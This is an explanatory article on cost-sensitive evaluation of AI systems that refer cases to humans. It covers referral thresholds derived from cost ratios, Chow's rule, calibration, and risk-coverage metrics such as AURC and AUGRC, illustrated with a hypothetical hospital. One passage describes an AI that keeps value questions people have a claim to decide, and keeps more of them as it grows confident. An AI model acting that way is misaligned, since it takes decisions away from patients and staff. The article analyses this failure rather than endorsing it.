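# Cost-sensitive metrics for AI systems that refer decisions to humans

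## The two referral errors and the threshold their costs imply

Many AI systems can refer a case to a person instead of deciding it themselves, for example when screening loan applications or answering patients' messages. Researchers have studied nearly the same thing under the names rejection, abstention, deferral and escalation, mostly for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys that work. In the arrangement it describes, the machine takes the cases it will probably get right and people take the rest, which saves labour as long as the rest stays small. A system that decides nearly everything makes too many mistakes, while one that decides almost nothing leaves people with the work it was supposed to take over. The right threshold for referral depends on how much harm each kind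 of mistake does.

### Four outcomes

A case either needs a human decision or does not, and the system either refers it to a human or decides it itself, so there are four possible outcomes. A *needed referral* sends a human a case that a human should decide. In a *missed referral*, the system decides such a case itself. An *unneeded referral* sends a human a case that the system could have decided properly. In the fourth outcome, the system rightly decides a case itself.

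In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI to handle 1,000 cases a week: requests to move appointments and questions about medication or discharge plans. Fifty of these cases contain a value question that staff should decide, such as whether a frail man should have an operation that may lengthen his life but will probably leave him dependent on others. The hospital can buy either of two systems.

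| Outcome in one week | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed referrals | 40 | 47 |
| Missed referrals | 10 | 3 |
| Unneeded referrals | 100 | 240 |
| Rightly kept | 850 | 710 |

System A sends staff 140 cases and makes 110 errors, while system B sends them 287 and makes 243 errors. If every error counts the same, a system that never refers anything would rank above both, because it would make only 50 errors, one for each value question it decided alone. Few hospitals would accept that ranking, because few would think that wasting a quarter of an hour of staff time does as much harm as wrongly automating a decision about surgery.

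### The cost table

The remedy is to write the harms down. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the standard treatment of such tables for decisions between two classes. Applied to referral, the simplest version looks like this:

| | Case did not need a human | Case needed a human |
|---|---|---|
| System keeps the case | 0 | R |
| System refers the case | 1 | 0 |

The unit is the harm of one unneeded referral. R, the *cost ratio*, is the harm of one missed referral divided by the harm of one unneeded referral. At R = 20, the hospital would accept twenty unneeded referrals to avoid one miss. The harm need not be financial; Elkan also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Multiplying every harm by the same positive number doesn't change which decisions are best, so the choice of unit doesn't matter.

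Elkan adds two conditions. In any sensible table, the wrong action must cost more than the right one for each of the two kinds of case. If a table breaks either condition, the same action is best for every case, whatever the probabilities. For instance, a manager who rated a missed referral as harmless would have no reason to refer anything.

### From the cost ratio to a threshold

At best, a system can estimate the probability p that a case needs a human. It can then use p and the cost table to decide whether to refer the case.

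1. Suppose the system keeps the case. This does harm only if the case needed a human, which has probability p and costs R. The expected cost of keeping is pR.
2. Suppose it refers the case. This wastes staff time only if the case did not need them, which has probability 1 − p and costs 1. The expected cost of referring is 1 − p.
3. Referring is cheaper when 1 − p < pR.
4. Adding p to both sides gives 1 < p(1 + R), so the system should refer when p > 1/(1 + R).

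The last expression is the *referral threshold*. At R = 20 it is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so a case goes to staff even if it is 94% likely to be routine. This is ordinary cost-sensitive reasoning. Elkan illustrates it with a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. In the hospital example, an AI that could not tell cases apart could only give each one the average probability, 5%. At R = 20 it should refer all thousand cases, because 950 wasted referrals cost 950 units and fifty misses would cost 1,000.

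*Fairness On The Ground*, a paper from a group at Facebook (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), applies the same calculation to an imagined doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. Her patients fall into four risk groups. In the 10% group, one of ten people has cancer, so treating everyone has a cost of 9 for the nine unnecessary treatments, while treating nobody has a cost of 4 for the untreated cancer. In the 25% group, two of eight people have cancer, so treating everyone has a cost of 6 and treating nobody has a cost of 8. She should treat the two riskier groups but not the two safer ones. The formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, which falls between the 10% and 25% groups.

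Bakalar and colleagues derive the formula by considering a small change in the doctor's threshold. Lowering it catches some cancers but adds some unnecessary treatments, and this is worthwhile only until the threshold reaches the level of risk at which one patient in five has the disease. The same reasoning applies to referral. Among cases exactly at the threshold, one in every 1 + R needs a human and the other R do not, which matches the number of unnecessary referrals the hospital said it would accept for each necessary one.

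The formula does not include the *base rate*, the share of all cases that need a human. In the cancer example, 26% of the women and 22% of the men have the disease, and a 20% threshold minimises cost in both groups. That threshold leaves 43% of the men's cancers and 22% of the women's untreated, so equal thresholds do not produce equal error rates. If value questions at the hospital doubled from 50 to 100 a week, the AI should refer more cases because more of them would have a high p, but the threshold should not change.

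Conversely, any threshold t implies a cost ratio R of (1 − t)/t, even if nobody chose that ratio. A system that refers only cases that are more likely than not to need a human has a threshold of 50%, which implies an R of 1. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms implicitly use this threshold because they are designed to maximize accuracy, so a team that never discusses costs is in effect treating the two errors as equally bad.

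Doctors' treatment thresholds can differ widely from those calculated from the harms of each error. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced the same calculation for deciding when to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed its use for tuberculosis. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of its treatment put the threshold at around a 2–3% probability of TB, but most clinicians in the same studies said they would not treat below 20–50%. The first range implies that a missed case is 32 to 49 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and the second implies a ratio between 1 and 4. The clinicians may have misjudged, or they may have been weighing something that the calculation left out. De Rooij and colleagues point to evidence that doctors count a death from unjustified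 treatment more heavily than other deaths, and in a Rwandan study the calculated threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9% once the researchers included cost and regret.

### When every referral costs something

The table above assigns no cost to a needed referral. A manager who pays for staff hours might object that a referral takes fifteen minutes whether or not the case needed it. Referring a case then always costs 1, the expected cost of keeping it is still pR, and the system should refer when p > 1/R.

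*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses this convention for agents built on large language models. In the paper's model, the human pays a labour cost each time the agent escalates a decision and a larger error cost each time the agent carries out a wrong one. If an error costs R times as much as an escalation, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − 1/R, and otherwise escalate.

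| Cost ratio R | Threshold if only unneeded referrals cost 1 | Threshold if every referral costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1% |

The gap between the columns is 1/(R(R + 1)), which shrinks quickly as R grows. At R = 20 it is a quarter of a percentage point, which is negligible. At R = 2 it is 17 points, enough to change whether a large share of doubtful cases are referred. At R = 1 the second convention gives no reason to refer anything, since a referral costs as much as the miss it prevents. The hospital example follows the first convention unless stated otherwise.

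Both conventions are special cases of a formula in Elkan's paper. Write K for the cost of a rightly kept case, U for an unneeded referral, M for a missed referral and N for a needed one. The threshold is

(U − K) / [(U − K) + (M − N)].

Setting K and N to 0, U to 1 and M to R gives a threshold of 1/(1 + R). Changing N to 1 gives 1/R. The threshold depends only on the ratio between how much more an unneeded referral costs than keeping the case and how much more a miss costs than referring it. This is why Elkan says that a table with four entries has a single degree of freedom for decisions. *CATWAY* (2026), a framework for robots that take spoken or written instructions, gives an example. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20 and asking the operator about it costs 2, so the possibility that an instruction is unsafe has a weight of 18 in the robot's decision.

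The two conventions therefore differ mainly in bookkeeping. A hospital that charges for every referral and sets R at 21 gets the same threshold as one that charges only for unneeded referrals and sets R at 20. It would be a mistake to set a ratio under one convention and apply it under the other.

Elkan warns about a related mistake, which he found in a well-known German credit dataset. Its cost table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. But no money changes hands when a bank refuses a loan, whoever the applicant is. Elkan concluded that the two refusal entries must be equal and that the table had mixed two baselines, with one cost measured against doing nothing and the other against a profit the bank might have made.

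The first referral convention has the same shape, with a cost of 0 for a needed referral and 1 for an unneeded one, although both take a quarter of an hour. The objection doesn't affect its threshold, because only differences within a column of the table affect a decision, but it does affect the totals. Suppose the hospital assigns a cost of 1 to needed referrals and raises the cost of a miss by 1 to match. The weekly total rises by exactly 50 for both system A and system B, since 50 cases need staff whichever system is running. The difference between two systems on the same caseload is therefore the same under either convention, but the difference between a ward with 50 value questions a week and one with 200 depends on which convention is used.

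R may also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20, and refusing a genuine one loses $20. Under these assumptions, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. A hospital might likewise want a much higher ratio for questions about resuscitation than for questions about visiting hours.

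### Chow's rule

The oldest version of this reasoning comes from machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading smudged characters as a statistical decision problem. The machine should either minimise expected harm under costs fixed in advance or make as few errors as possible at a given rejection rate. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the best rejection rule and a general relation between the share of characters a machine rejects and the share it gets wrong.

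Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state Chow's rule in modern form in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. The machine should give its most likely answer if the probability of that answer exceeds 1 − c, and reject otherwise. For a yes/no question, this means rejecting when the probability of "yes" is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the machine answers when that probability is below 20% or above 80%, and rejects otherwise. Because a rejection costs c even when the machine would have been right, Chow's rule follows the "every referral costs" convention, with R equal to 1/c.

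In most yes/no decisions, the two wrong answers do unequal harm. Suppose an AI must decide whether a patient who has sent a message needs a call back today. Let C_FN be the cost of wrongly answering "no" (a false negative), C_FP the cost of wrongly answering "yes" (a false positive), c the cost of a human review, and q the probability that the right answer is "yes". Answering "no" has an expected cost of q × C_FN, and answering "yes" has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP. If we assume for now that reviewers make no mistakes, a review costs only c. Review is then better than answering "no" when q > c/C_FN, and better than answering "yes" when q < 1 − c/C_FP. The AI should refer the decision when q is between those two values and otherwise decide for itself.

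With C_FN = 100, C_FP = 10 and c = 2, the limits are 2/100 and 1 − 2/10, or 2% and 80%. A few cases show the rule at work:

| Probability of "yes" | Expected cost of "no" | Expected cost of "yes" | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Answer "no" |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | Refer |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 2 | Refer |
| 90% | 90 | 1 | 2 | Answer "yes" |

The band is lopsided because a wrong "no" costs more than a wrong "yes". The AI is surer of its answer at 5% than at 85%, but it should refer the first case and decide the second itself. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, apply the rule to forecasts of whether a stretch of the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. A forecast of "safe" goes to an expert if its chance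 of being wrong exceeds 1%, while a forecast of "too warm" goes only if that chance exceeds 33.3%. They point out that no single threshold on the chance of error works for both forecasts.

As the cost of a review rises, the band narrows from both sides. It disappears when c/C_FN reaches 1 − c/C_FP, which happens at c = C_FN × C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP). With costs of 100 and 10, that limit is about 9.1. Above it, no case is uncertain enough to justify a review, and the AI should answer "yes" whenever q exceeds 10/110, or 9.1%. When the two errors both cost 1, the limit is 0.5. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that in this case the more likely of the two answers always has a probability of at least 50%, so even a coin toss, which is wrong half the time, costs less on average than a rejection that costs more than 0.5.

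The rule carries over to any number of possible answers. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give the general form, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected cost and reject if that cost exceeds the cost of rejection. The rule's practical weakness, they note, is that someone has to state the cost of a rejection in the same unit as the harm of an error, and the two often come in different units, such as minutes of a nurse's time and complications after surgery. One way to avoid this is to fix either a tolerable rate of harm or the share of cases the machine must handle, and optimise the other. Franc and colleagues prove that each of these problems has a solution of the same form, with a cut-off on expected harm. A team that chooses this approach still sets a cost of rejection implicitly, through the cut-off.

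Doctors use a similar three-way rule. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease: the doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and orders a test in between. The test corresponds to human review in an AI system. The decision threshold in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* also covers medical referral, where a patient is sent to a higher level of care.

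### Doubt about the answer and the claim to decide

Chow's rule refers a case because the machine may be wrong. The hospital's fifty value questions may need staff even when the machine is right, because people can have a claim to decide something that does not depend on deciding it better. If an AI recommended what the best team on the ward would recommend about the frail man's operation, the choice would still belong to him and the people caring for him. Bakalar and colleagues touch on this when they admit that their cancer example is simplified, because the decision to have chemotherapy is highly personal for patients and their care teams.

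This affects which probability goes into the formula. In the hospital example, p is the probability that a case needs a human, for whatever reason, and which reasons count is open to dispute. A system that used its own chance of error as p would keep all the value questions it could answer confidently instead of referring them to a human, and it would keep more of them if it improved.

### When the probabilities are wrong

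Every threshold so far assumes *calibration*, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the cases to which a calibrated system gives a 5% chance of needing a human, about 5% do need one. A miscalibrated system in effect applies a different threshold from the one chosen. Suppose the hospital sets R at 20, but the AI's estimates are half the true probabilities. The AI still refers cases above a stated 4.8%, but that now corresponds to a true probability of 9.5%. It behaves exactly as a calibrated system would with R set at 9.5.

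DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a version of this for an agent whose confidence is off by a constant amount. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should act when its chance of being right is at least 75%. An agent that overestimates its chance by ten points will act whenever the true chance is at least 65%, while one that underestimates it by ten points will escalate whenever the true chance is below 85%. Expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

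Rebalancing the training data can cause a much larger distortion. When one kind of case is rare, developers often discard common examples or duplicate rare ones. Elkan showed that multiplying the number of routine cases by 1/R makes a learner that uses a 50% threshold behave as though the threshold were 1/(1 + R). But he recommended training on the original data and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities, because rebalancing has little effect on the standard learning methods he examined. The distortion arises when a team rebalances the data and also applies the threshold. Suppose half the cases in the hospital AI's training set needed a human, but only 5% do on the wards. By Elkan's correction for a changed base rate, an output of 4.8% then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.26%. A team that applied the 4.8% threshold would be running the system as if R were 380,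 and would send staff far too many routine cases.

Teams can measure the threshold they are really using. Bakalar and colleagues distinguish the decision threshold, the score at which a system acts, from the implied threshold, the share of cases at that score that turn out to be positive. The hospital could collect cases that scored close to 4.8% and ask staff which needed a human. If one in ten did, instead of one in 21, the system is running at an R of 9. A plain average over nearby cases tends to be too low, because low scores are usually far more common than high ones, so Bakalar and colleagues fit a line through the cases around the threshold and use the line's value at the threshold.

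A system can also rank its cases well and still refer the wrong number of them. On the river data, Yu and colleagues built a separate estimator of the forecast's chance of error, and it ranked errors slightly better than the forecast's own confidence did. It still cost more, at 0.567 units a day against 0.416 for Chow's rule, and it referred 44% of days to experts against 31%. Yu and colleagues note that the estimator had to judge risks near 1% after learning from 1,195 days, of which about 98 contained errors. Any high cost ratio creates this difficulty because it pushes the threshold down to small probabilities, where a system has the fewest examples to learn from and where being off by two percentage points can triple the effective threshold.

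The remedies are partial. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better on remote-sensing images. Recalibrating the scores on fresh cases helps as long as future cases resemble those. Many classifiers learn only how inputs relate to answers, and carry no information about whether an input resembles their training data, so Hendrickx and colleagues treat *novelty* as a ground for rejection separate from ambiguity. For an unfamiliar input, a stated probability of 1% may mean very little. Yu and colleagues therefore add a gate that raises the estimated risk to at least one half for any day too unlike the training data. At ten other river stations, every day set off the gate, so the system sent every day for review.

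## Risk-coverage curves and what they leave out

Each threshold gives a system one operating point, with a certain number of missed referrals and of cases sent to people. Researchers comparing systems often don't know which threshold a user will choose, so they plot the results for every threshold as a *risk-coverage curve*. El-Yaniv and Wiener laid the foundations for this approach in 2010, starting from an idealised setting with noise-free data. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks and pointed out that any confidence score can be used to reject cases.

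### Building the curve

Suppose a system has answered five cases, and we sort them from the one it was most confident about to the one it was least confident about. It got the second and fifth wrong. We start with a cut-off so high that the system keeps only the first case, then lower it one case at a time. If the system keeps k of N cases and makes e errors among them, then:

- coverage = k/N
- selective risk = e/k
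- generalized risk = e/N, which equals selective risk × coverage

| Last case kept | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2nd | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3rd | Right | 60% | 1 | 33.3% | 20% |
| 4th | Right | 80% | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 5th | Wrong | 100% | 2 | 40% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. It can rise or fall as coverage grows, because each correct answer that follows an error lowers the error rate. Generalized risk never falls as coverage grows.

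With thousands of cases and a useful confidence score, selective risk usually falls as the system rejects more. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018), a network that sorts photographs into 100 categories was wrong on about 29% of 10,000 test images when it had to classify them all, but on only about 6% of the half it was most confident about. Rejecting cases at random would give a flat line at the overall error rate, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses as its baseline.

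### The area under the curve

To compare confidence scores with a single number, Geifman and colleagues proposed the *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC. It is the average of the selective risks at every coverage:

AURC = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N)/N,

where S_k is the selective risk when the system keeps k cases. For the five cases it is (0 + 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.25 + 0.4)/5, or 0.297. Lower is better.

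Even a perfect confidence score cannot bring AURC to zero if the classifier makes mistakes, because full coverage includes those mistakes. The best possible order puts both errors last, which gives selective risks of 0, 0, 0, 25% and 40% and an area of 0.13. *Excess AURC* is the actual area minus this minimum, here 0.167. For large test sets, Geifman and colleagues approximate the minimum by r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the overall error rate. On their 10,000 photographs, the approximation gives 0.04800 and the exact sum is 0.04802. With five cases, the approximation gives 0.094 instead of 0.13.

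*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) attributes the excess to five sources: noise in the data, a model too simple for the task, poor ordering of cases, small samples, and a remainder from imperfect training or changed conditions. The paper also shows that recalibrating the scores does not reduce the excess if it leaves the order of cases unchanged. In tests on the same set of photographs, temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy but barely changed the excess area. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the area most, because it changed the order of cases.

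The area under the curve therefore does not reveal the calibration faults described earlier, because an AI that halves every probability has the same curve as a calibrated one.

### The weight of confident errors

An error at rank t adds 1/k to the selective risk at S_k for every k ≥ t, so it adds (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)/N to AURC. In a test set of 1,000 cases, an error on the case the system is most confident about adds nearly eleven times as much to AURC as an error at rank 500.

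*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weight is excessive. Selective risk suits a patient who knows that the system has kept her case and wants to know how likely the system is to be wrong. Someone judging the whole system needs the generalized risk, which is the chance that any incoming case will end as an undetected error. The paper therefore averages generalized risk over all coverages to get the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). An error at rank t of N contributes (N − t + 1)/N² to AUGRC, so in 1,000 cases an error at rank 1 counts only about twice as much as one at rank 500.

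For the five cases, the average of the generalized risks is 0.20. Joining the points with straight lines from the origin gives 0.16, and the gap between the two methods shrinks as the test set grows. Traub and colleagues show that the second version depends on only two quantities:

AUGRC = (1 − q) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the accuracy and q is the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. Here a is 0.6. A right answer outranks a wrong one in four of the six possible pairs, so q is 2/3 and the formula gives 0.08 + 0.08. The result is half the chance that, of two randomly drawn cases, the more confident one is wrong. Raising either a or q always improves the score.

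AURC doesn't have this property. Suppose two systems each make five predictions, and the first has errors at ranks 1 and 5 while the second has errors at ranks 2 and 4. Both are 60% accurate, and both rank a right answer above a wrong one in three of six pairs. Computed as a plain average, AUGRC is 0.24 for both, but AURC is 0.497 for the first and 0.347 for the second. Traub and colleagues built an example with 20 predictions in which AURC gives the better score to a system that is both less accurate and worse at ordering its cases.

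The same reversal occurred on real photographs. One method was more accurate than another and ordered its cases better, but AURC ranked it lower. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and four of them, all at high confidence, caused the first four peaks in its curve. The images it got wrong with high confidence were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly measure faults in the dataset's labels. On five of six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which of 13 confidence scores were in the top three.

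Three of the same researchers had earlier recommended AURC as the main metric in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), because it combines accuracy and quality of ordering in one number. AUGRC does too, but it weights errors differently. Neither metric weights errors by the harm they cause. At any single threshold, every error the system keeps counts the same, and a confident error gets extra weight only because the system keeps it at more of the thresholds in the average.

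### Ties, end points and small samples

Published areas under the curve can also differ because of how they are computed. Jaeger and colleagues found two faults in public code. One was in the code from Geifman and colleagues, which treated cases with identical scores as if the system had ranked them, so the result depended on their arbitrary order. If the top two of our five cases both had a confidence of 99%, AURC would be 0.297 with the right answer listed first and 0.497 with the wrong one first. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, averages over the possible orders, which here gives 0.397.

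The other fault was in code by Corbière and colleagues. When many cases share the top score, no threshold can separate them, so the curve has no points at the lowest coverages. The code let the risk drop to zero there, which rewarded systems for giving many cases the same top score. Jaeger and colleagues instead extend the risk at the lowest measured coverage back to zero coverage.

It can still be unclear where a risk-coverage curve ends. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a claim that a yes/no flag on a language model's reasoning detects errors better than other cheap signals. The flag accepted 221 of 300 reasoning chains, or 73.7%, and could not rank the rest. The original AURC figures did not closely match either a full curve or one that stopped at 73.7% coverage, so the reproduction calculated both. The claim failed overall on both curves, but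 for one model the flag outperformed the other signals only on the shortened curve.

Pooling results can also change the area under the curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained and tested its classifier on five splits of the data and recalibrated it separately for each. The confidence scores from different splits were therefore not strictly comparable, and according to the paper, the area for the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five areas.

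Small test sets make the AURC estimate unreliable even when the code is right. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that with unlimited data, AURC would be an average of the errors, each weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 at the median confidence and 4.6 at the 99th percentile. It grows without limit towards the top, so a few confident cases can dominate the estimate from a small sample.

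Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate is biased in general but converges on the true value. Their bound on its error shrinks as √(ln n / n), so going from 100 cases to 10,000 reduces the bound about sevenfold. They also tested a simpler substitute that Franc and colleagues had proposed as a lower bound. It stayed well below the true area, and doubling it usually gave too high a value. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the same rank-based weights to language models. In simulations, *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) found that AURC also varied more between models trained on fewer cases.

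### Errors that do unequal harm

The usual risk-coverage curve counts every error as 1. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *UtilityBench* that two systems with right and wrong answers at the same ranks have the same AURC and the same excess AURC, however much harm their errors do. In the five-case example, if the error at rank 2 concerned resuscitation and the one at rank 5 concerned visiting hours, swapping them would change neither number.

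A more harmful system can even have the better AURC. Suppose one system's only error is about resuscitation, at rank 4, and a second system's only error is about visiting hours, at rank 2. AURC is 0.09 for the first and 0.257 for the second, so the first scores better. Lei and colleagues propose an alternative area that adds 1 for each right answer and subtracts the harm of each wrong one. If the resuscitation error has a harm of 20 and the visiting-hours error has a harm of 1, the second system scores better on their measure.

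They tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions and used other language models to judge how serious a failure on each question would be. Three of the models each answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but scored 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 on the new measure. Unequal harm explains only part of this difference, because the three models also declined unanswerable questions at different rates, from 82% to 90%.

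Teams that use generalized risk can make a similar correction by weighting each error by its estimated harm instead of counting it as 1, since Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to accept any measure of error. This still leaves out the cost of a referral.

### Putting a price on referrals

For the hospital, the errors on the curve are missed referrals. System A, from the first section, keeps 860 of 1,000 cases and misses 10 referrals, so its coverage is 86.0% and its generalized risk is 1.0%. System B keeps 713 and misses 3, so its coverage is 71.3% and its generalized risk is 0.3%. A risk-coverage plot shows that B makes fewer errors and A handles more cases, but it can't show which system is better because it doesn't specify how many more cases a system must keep to make up for one more missed referral.

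The cost ratio R supplies the missing price. Suppose every referral costs 1 and every missed referral costs R. In a week with N cases,

total cost = R × (missed referrals) + (cases referred).

Dividing by N turns missed referrals into generalized risk, G, and cases referred into one minus coverage, 1 − C. So

cost per case = RG + (1 − C).

Now plot coverage along the horizontal axis and generalized risk up the vertical one. All points with the same cost per case, k, satisfy

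G = C/R − (1 − k)/R,

which is a straight line with a slope of 1/R. Lines further down and to the right are cheaper. At R = 21, the hospital would accept one more missed referral only if the AI took at least 21 more cases off its staff. On a plot of selective risk the points of equal cost would lie on curves, which are harder to compare by eye.

A costs 0.010R + 0.140 per case and B costs 0.003R + 0.287. They tie when 0.007R = 0.147, which gives R = 21. Both then cost 0.35 per case and lie on the same equal-cost line. If only unneeded referrals have a cost, they tie at R = 20, so the two conventions again differ by 1.

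| R | Never refer | System A | System B | Refer everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0.10** | 0.16 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | **0.24** | 0.32 | 1 |
| 21 | 1.05 | **0.35** | **0.35** | 1 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 1.14 | **0.59** | 1 |
| 300 | 15.00 | 3.14 | 1.19 | **1** |

Each of the four options is best for some range of R. Never referring is best when R is below 3.5, A is best between 3.5 and 21, B is best between 21 and about 238, and referring everything is best above that. The hospital therefore doesn't need an exact value of R to choose. If its managers agree that a missed referral is at least 30 but less than 200 times as bad as a referral, they should buy B.

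The same lines show where to set the threshold for a single system. At any coverage, the slope of the generalized-risk curve is the probability that the next case the system keeps will be an error. Cost is lowest where this slope reaches 1/R, which is the threshold derived earlier.

### Averaging over thresholds nobody would choose

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) weights every coverage equally, including those that no sensible user would choose. In the five-case example, the cost per case is 0.2R + 0.6 at a coverage of 40%, 0.2R + 0.4 at 60% and 0.2R + 0.2 at 80%. Coverages of 40% and 60% are therefore never the best choice, because 80% always costs less, but they account for 56% of the AURC. The system should keep all five cases if R is below 1, four if it is between 1 and 3, and only one if it is above 3.

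AUGRC has the same weakness, although its link to cost is clearer. Averaging RG + (1 − C) over all coverages gives R × AUGRC + ½, so the system with the lower AUGRC would have the lower average cost if someone picked the coverage at random. This is true for any positive R, so the ranking can't depend on R, even though the choice between A and B depends entirely on it. A hospital with enough staff for 300 referrals a week would never run its AI below 70% coverage, but 70% of the coverages in the average lie below that point. Lei and colleagues' measure weights errors by harm, but it also averages over every coverage.

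The system with the best average can therefore be the wrong one for a particular user. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which studies errors on critical classes such as serious diagnoses, describes a method that did better than its rivals at coverages of 50–70% and worse at 80%. Its area was favourable, but it would have been a poor choice for someone working at 80%. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC that leaves out irrelevant coverages. Other scores average over a range of cost ratios instead of coverages.

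Another approach is to report a few points on the curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage, as well as the AURC. Comparing two systems at the same coverage is useful because both refer the same number of cases, so the one with fewer errors has the lower cost at any R. But the two systems may reach their lowest costs at different coverages, so the comparison can still mislead a buyer who can set each threshold separately.

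A team can also fix the risk it will tolerate and report how much the system can then handle, as *When should we trust the annotation?* does. Fixing the risk implicitly sets a cost ratio. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper gives an algorithm that looks for the threshold with the highest coverage that keeps selective risk below a chosen limit with high probability. Jaeger and colleagues tried it on photographs with a 15% limit. It worked on images like those used to set the threshold, but the guarantee began to fail when they corrupted the images.

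## Scoring a system by the cost of its errors

A hospital choosing between two systems with fixed thresholds doesn't need a whole curve. It can count each system's errors, multiply the missed referrals by R and add the unneeded ones. If needed referrals cost nothing, the options in the hospital example compare as follows:

| Option | Missed referrals | Unneeded referrals | Weekly cost | Cheapest when R is |
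|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refer | 50 | 0 | 50R | below 2.5 |
| System A | 10 | 100 | 10R + 100 | 2.5 to 20 |
| System B | 3 | 240 | 3R + 240 | 20 to about 237 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 950 | 950 | above about 237 |

A and B tie when 10R + 100 = 3R + 240, which gives R = 20 and a cost of 300 each. The previous section put the tie at 21 because it also counted needed referrals. B prevents seven more misses a week than A but makes 140 more unneeded referrals, or 20 for each extra miss it prevents. This number is the *crossover ratio* of the two systems.

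Some systems are never the best choice. Suppose a third vendor offers a compromise between A and B, with 8 misses and 150 unneeded referrals a week. It costs less than A only when R is above 25 and less than B only when R is below 18. At R = 20 it costs 310, more than either A or B. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives a graphical test for this using a *ROC graph*, which here would plot the share of value questions a system refers against the share of routine cases it refers. Options with equal cost lie on a straight line, and only those on the outer boundary of the plotted points, the convex hull, can have the lowest cost at some ratio. The third vendor's system falls just inside the boundary.

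The crossover also depends on small counts. If B had missed five value questions that week instead of three, it would tie with A at R = 28. If it had missed only one, they would tie at about 16. The hospital should count errors for much longer than a week before it relies on the figure of 20.

### The ratios inside accuracy and F1

Most evaluations report a standard score and never mention a cost ratio. The score contains one anyway.

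| Option | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refer | 95.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| System A | 89.0% | 84.7% | 0.42 |
| System B | 75.7% | 84.4% | 0.28 |
| Refer everything | 5.0% | 50.0% | 0.10 |

All three scores rank A above B, and would still do so for a hospital with R = 100, where A costs 1,100 a week and B costs 540.

Accuracy gives a miss and an unneeded referral equal weight, a ratio of 1. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of value questions that the system refers and the share of routine cases that it keeps. Each miss lowers the first share by 1/50 and each unneeded referral lowers the second by 1/950, so a miss counts 19 times as much. A is barely ahead because this ratio is just below the crossover of 20. The ratio depends only on the mix of cases. If a fifth of the hospital's cases needed a human, a miss would count only four times as much.

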